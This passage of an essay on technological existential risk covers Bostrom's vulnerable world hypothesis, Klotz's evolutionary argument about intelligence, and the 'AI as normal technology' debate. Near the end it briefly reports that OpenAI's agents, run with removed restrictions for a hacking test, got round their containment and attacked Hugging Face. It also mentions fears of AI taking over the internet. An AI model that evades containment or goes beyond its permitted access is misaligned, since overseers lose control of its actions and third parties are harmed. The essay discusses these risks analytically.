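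Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that they were comparing opportunities to kill with opportunities to save lives. Most drivers could kill several people on any day. To save as many, a driver would have to come across people in danger and be able to help them. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it took a ten-year campaign in every affected country, while spreading a disease takes less time and knowledge.

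They are right about opportunities, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people take them. Far more people work in hospitals than plan massacres, which helps explain why life expectancy rose during the century that produced nuclear weapons. The asymmetry matters most when one successful attack can't be undone, because the people trying to prevent it have to succeed every time. Persson and Savulescu use the term *Ultimate Harm* for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that life will continue forever.

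Harris has two better objections. The first is that fools are as dangerous as villains. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that a global village will have global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and claim only that better morals are necessary, not that they are enough. The second is that while everyone waits for a moral treatment that may never come, people will die of diseases that cleverer scientists could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would hold back research on the moral treatment itself.

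Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed to wait. They suspect that technological progress has been bad overall since around the middle of the last century, when people acquired the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. But they want science to continue because it might find ways to make people more altruistic and fair. They therefore propose only that some research effort go into moral improvement, and they admit it may come too late.

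### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a secret for long, because he could only have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet by explaining the danger to them. No government could have confiscated every piece of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

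Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless some present conditions change. At present, the police cannot reliably stop a small group before it acts, states have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

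He describes four ways in which a technology could be ruinous:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Powerful states gain by using their weapons | A first strike that destroys all of the enemy's missiles |
| Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times as severe as the real kind |
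| Nobody foresees the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Only the first of these requires malice. Something like the last has happened on a smaller scale. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

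Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that moral improvement would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. Suppose nobody knows how many such people it would take, and the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. If 1,000 such people exist, the risk is 60%, and if 500 exist, it is still 54%. To reduce the risk much, a moral treatment would have to reach almost everyone, including those who least want it.

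Bostrom's general solution is much stronger policing within countries and much stronger cooperation between them. In the extreme case, everyone would wear a collar with cameras and microphones, and software would alert officers to anything suspicious. He says this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that he says mass surveillance would be necessary only for a particular kind of discovery, such as a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single use.

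Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, imagine something similar, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only atrocious ones. They think it would leave people with extensive freedom, which would be true if whoever ran it had good judgement about what is atrocious. A government that could stop every terrorist could also stop every protest, and people would have no way to correct it. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about these dangers, so his paper does not show that the remedy would be better than the risk.

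### A hundred discoveries

Small risks add up. Suppose people will make 100 powerful discoveries, and each has an independent 1% chance of being ruinous. The chance of escaping ruin every time is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If better defences halve each risk, the chance rises to about 61%. But after 200 discoveries it is back to about 37%, so halving the risk only delays the danger.

The first two rows of the table show these cases. The other two change one assumption each.

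| Assumption | Chance of escaping 100 discoveries | Chance of escaping 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance of being ruinous | 37% | 13% |
| Defences halve each chance | 61% | 37% |
| The first chance is 1%, and each later one is 2% smaller than the one before | 65% | 61% |
| There is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, with a 10% risk from each discovery, and otherwise there is no risk | 90% | 90% |

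In the third row, the chance of escaping never falls below 60%, however many discoveries people make. Defences that keep improving can therefore put a lower limit on the chance of escaping, which a single improvement cannot do.

In the last row, each discovery still has a 1% chance of being ruinous, as in the first row, but the risks are not independent because they have a common cause. Weapons of mass destruction may be easy or hard to build, depending on the laws of nature, and if they are hard to build, all the discoveries are safe. Someone who treats such risks as independent will be too pessimistic. After making 100 discoveries, people in that world could also be almost sure that such weapons were hard to build, although only survivors would be around to draw that conclusion.

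Assuming that discoveries are independent can also understate the risk. Bostrom suggests that elastic bands join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. A cheap way to edit genes, for instance, makes many later discoveries easier, some of them dangerous. Defences can also fail together. If one overworked agency guards against every threat, a budget cut raises all the risks at once. And the risk from an old discovery may grow as more people learn to use it, even after humanity has survived it for decades.

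### Klotz on the evolutionary record

Klotz goes further than Bostrom and suggests that general intelligence by its nature tends to endanger the species that has it. He begins by noting that cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 3 billion years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and sharks for over 400 million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted some 1,500 times as long without general intelligence.

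Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species, including every dinosaur except the birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, as they spread into places the dinosaurs had left empty. Small, unspecialised animals also did best in the extinction 252 million years ago, which was worse. He finds no study of these events that lists intelligence among the traits that helped.

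A large brain may even be a handicap, because a trait that helps individuals survive can still put their species at risk. Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in 2016 that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. They have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so their numbers recover slowly. Klotz contrasts this with the lower death rates of large-brained birds.

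Klotz's central claim is that no other way of life generates threats to its own existence. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks this was no accident, because the ability to change the world in any way one likes includes the ability to wreck it, and people cannot foresee all the effects of their changes. A machine with general intelligence would be in the same position even if it were well aligned, and might get into trouble much faster.

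Klotz concludes that the long-term value of intelligence is unknown, so those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. He does not claim to have proved that intelligence is harmful or that humanity is doomed. He adds that if the machines could suffer, their makers would owe them a decent life, much as parents owe their children one, and would have to ask whether it was fair to create beings with a trait as dangerous as intelligence.

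### Testing the evolutionary argument

The comparison of ages is unfair because it sets one species against whole groups of species. There are more than 500 living species of shark, and none of them is 400 million years old. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so our 300,000 years is unremarkable. The fair comparison for sharks would be vertebrates, the group we belong to, which is older still. Klotz acknowledges another problem, that we see only the lineages that survived. Biologists estimate that over 99% of species that ever lived are extinct, and almost none of them had anything like our intelligence.

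The mass extinctions did not test general intelligence either, since no animal alive at the time had it. They might have tested brain size, but the evidence is mixed. Christopher Torres and colleagues suggested in 2021 that larger forebrains may have helped the ancestors of living birds survive the asteroid when other birds did not. Mammals with larger brains are more prone to extinction mostly because they breed slowly, and many of them are in danger because people hunt them or clear their forests. These causes hardly seem to apply to eight billion humans, let alone to software that anyone can copy in seconds.

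Traits other than intelligence can also harm the organisms that have them. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 the herd had grown to about 6,000 and eaten most of the lichen, and nearly all the reindeer starved that winter. Klotz's own example, cyanobacteria, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time and may have set off an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria too.

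Only one species with general intelligence survives, so nobody can tell whether such intelligence usually leads to ruin. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct kinds of human, also had large brains and made tools, but Bostrom thinks our better technology probably helped wipe them out. If so, they died out partly because others were more intelligent. That is a reason to worry about rival states and more intelligent machines, but it doesn't show that intelligent species destroy themselves.

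Klotz says the strongest objection to his view is that intelligence can prevent extinction. People have eradicated smallpox. Famines kill a far smaller share of the population than they did a century ago, although governments have caused some of the worst famines since then. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 60 times as wide, but people would have a chance of finding one that size many years before it hit.

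These achievements are less relevant to extinction than they seem. If natural disasters had a one in 100,000 chance of ending our species each year, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting the 300,000 years it has, so the natural risk is probably less than 0.1% a century. This estimate is somewhat shaky, because only a species that survived could make it. Even perfect protection against asteroids and volcanoes would not make up for weapons that added a 1% risk each century. This supports Klotz's argument much better than the horseshoe crabs do. Intelligence may well have made our extinction more likely while making most people's lives longer and healthier.

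Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on whether persistence is the right measure. Klotz chose it because it does not favour clever species and because a species has to survive to achieve anything else. But persistence matters to people mainly because of the lives it makes possible. Few parents would want their descendants to become horseshoe crabs, even if they then lasted 450 million years, and a long future with nobody to enjoy it would be worse than a shorter human one.

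Klotz finds some further support in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations among billions of planets. Perhaps they all destroyed themselves, or perhaps life starts very rarely or hardly ever becomes intelligent. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in 2018 that if we take seriously our uncertainty about these steps, there is a substantial chance that we are alone. The silence is also poor evidence that civilisations die by building AGI, because machines that had replaced their makers could spread through space, and we do not see them either.

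The claim about aligned machines is partly right. If two rival governments each had an obedient system that designed weapons, both could come to fear a first strike even though neither system had misbehaved. A system that cared about everyone would have good reason to refuse such work and to look for dangers that people had missed. But it could still miscalculate, as the bomb designers did in 1954, and it might arrive too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts highly destructive technologies among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, and advises against leaving every problem to an aligned superintelligence, because some would arise before it could help.

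### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society can keep up. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. We have much the same brains as our Stone Age ancestors but far more power, because we have inherited tools, knowledge and institutions. A machine could therefore be very capable and have little power, as long as people limited what it could access. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to be similarly slow to adopt AI, especially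 where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems.

They also want to make society resilient, so that attacks do less damage, rather than relying on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the model can't reliably screen out fraud, but an email filter or a bank can still stop it. Attackers also need more than intelligence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

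In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant. That November, in a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect AI to transform the world much sooner, they agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. So the two camps disagree mainly about whether that will happen. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes one test. The slow-diffusion view implies that AI agents should get better at long tasks gradually, whereas *Grounded Scaling* predicts a sharp improvement once agents work in settings that reliably check their results.

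Slow diffusion offers limited reassurance, because defenders are often slower than attackers to adopt new tools. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it uses an AI system to protect its network, while a criminal gang faces none of these delays. If institutions take years to adopt a tool that attackers adopt in a week, the slow diffusion that protects jobs also leaves those institutions vulnerable for longer.

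In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) is even more sceptical about the machines. He wrote it the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He replies that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models will not be enough, and that the idea of self-improving machines is a trope from the 1960s. He doesn't say which innovations are missing, and AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which they didn't in I. J. Good's day. But that work could speed up and still run into limits, so neither side has settled the matter.

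His second point is that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. This matters more here because it holds even if superintelligence is impossible. In Newport's account, OpenAI wanted a good score on a hacking test, so it took a technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment. The result was the attack on Hugging Face. If the companies carry on as they are, he expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not a catastrophe.

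The events of 2026 support some of these predictions better than others:

| Prediction | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI changes work slowly | Total employment in the most exposed occupations has grown, though young workers have lost ground |
| Ordinary precautions can keep AI systems within limits | OpenAI's agents got round the separation that was meant to keep them apart |
| Resilient institutions limit the damage | Hugging Face cut the agents off, and the damage was small |
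| Chasing superintelligence makes companies careless | The attack fits this, though nobody has shown that the belief caused it |

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply to the second row that OpenAI's precautions were bad and that better ones exist. Newport says much the same. But safeguards help only if people use them, and a leading company under competitive pressure did not use enough. The damage was small, but that is weak evidence about a larger attack. If the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears has not happened by September 2027, Newport's forecast will look better, but that would not prove the takeover was impossible.

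None of this answers Bostrom's example of a hypothetical bomb made of glass and metal, which needs no superintelligence. Society can adapt to a technology that spreads over decades and does its damage gradually, but it has much less chance against a discovery that anyone can use as soon as they hear of it.

### Protective technologies first

People may not be able to stop dangerous inventions, but they can affect the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that threaten them. He would fund the detection of disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, and discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being allowed to buy a machine that makes it.

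Developing defences before the dangers they guard against helps even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it. But researchers have to guess what a discovery will lead to before they make it, and competing inventors have little reason to wait. The same research may also serve both defence and attack, since a scientist who learns how to stop a virus often learns what makes it dangerous. An early start is not enough if attack stays easier than defence, and Bostrom points out that there may never be a good defence against nuclear weapons.

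Nobody has tested the proposal as a general policy, but protection has come early in some cases. In the 1960s both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines, which were almost impossible to find. A first strike could no longer prevent retaliation, so both sides had less reason to launch one. Many strategists think this made the Cold War more stable. It also depended on luck, because submarines would have been easier to find if the sea were easier to see through.

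Vaccine research gives more direct evidence. Before 2020, scientists working on an earlier coronavirus had learned how to hold one of its proteins in the shape needed for a vaccine. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus that January, companies could design vaccines within days. Britain began vaccinating the public 11 months later, far sooner than for any earlier new disease. Estimates of the lives saved range from about 2.5 million over the whole pandemic to nearly 20 million in the first year of vaccination alone. But the virus had killed more than 1.5 million people before vaccination began. An attacker could also choose a disease for which nobody had done the early research.

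Even a defence that is developed in time has to reach the people who need it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world, locking files and demanding a ransom. English hospitals that had not installed the fix, or had not otherwise protected their networks, were among the victims, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.
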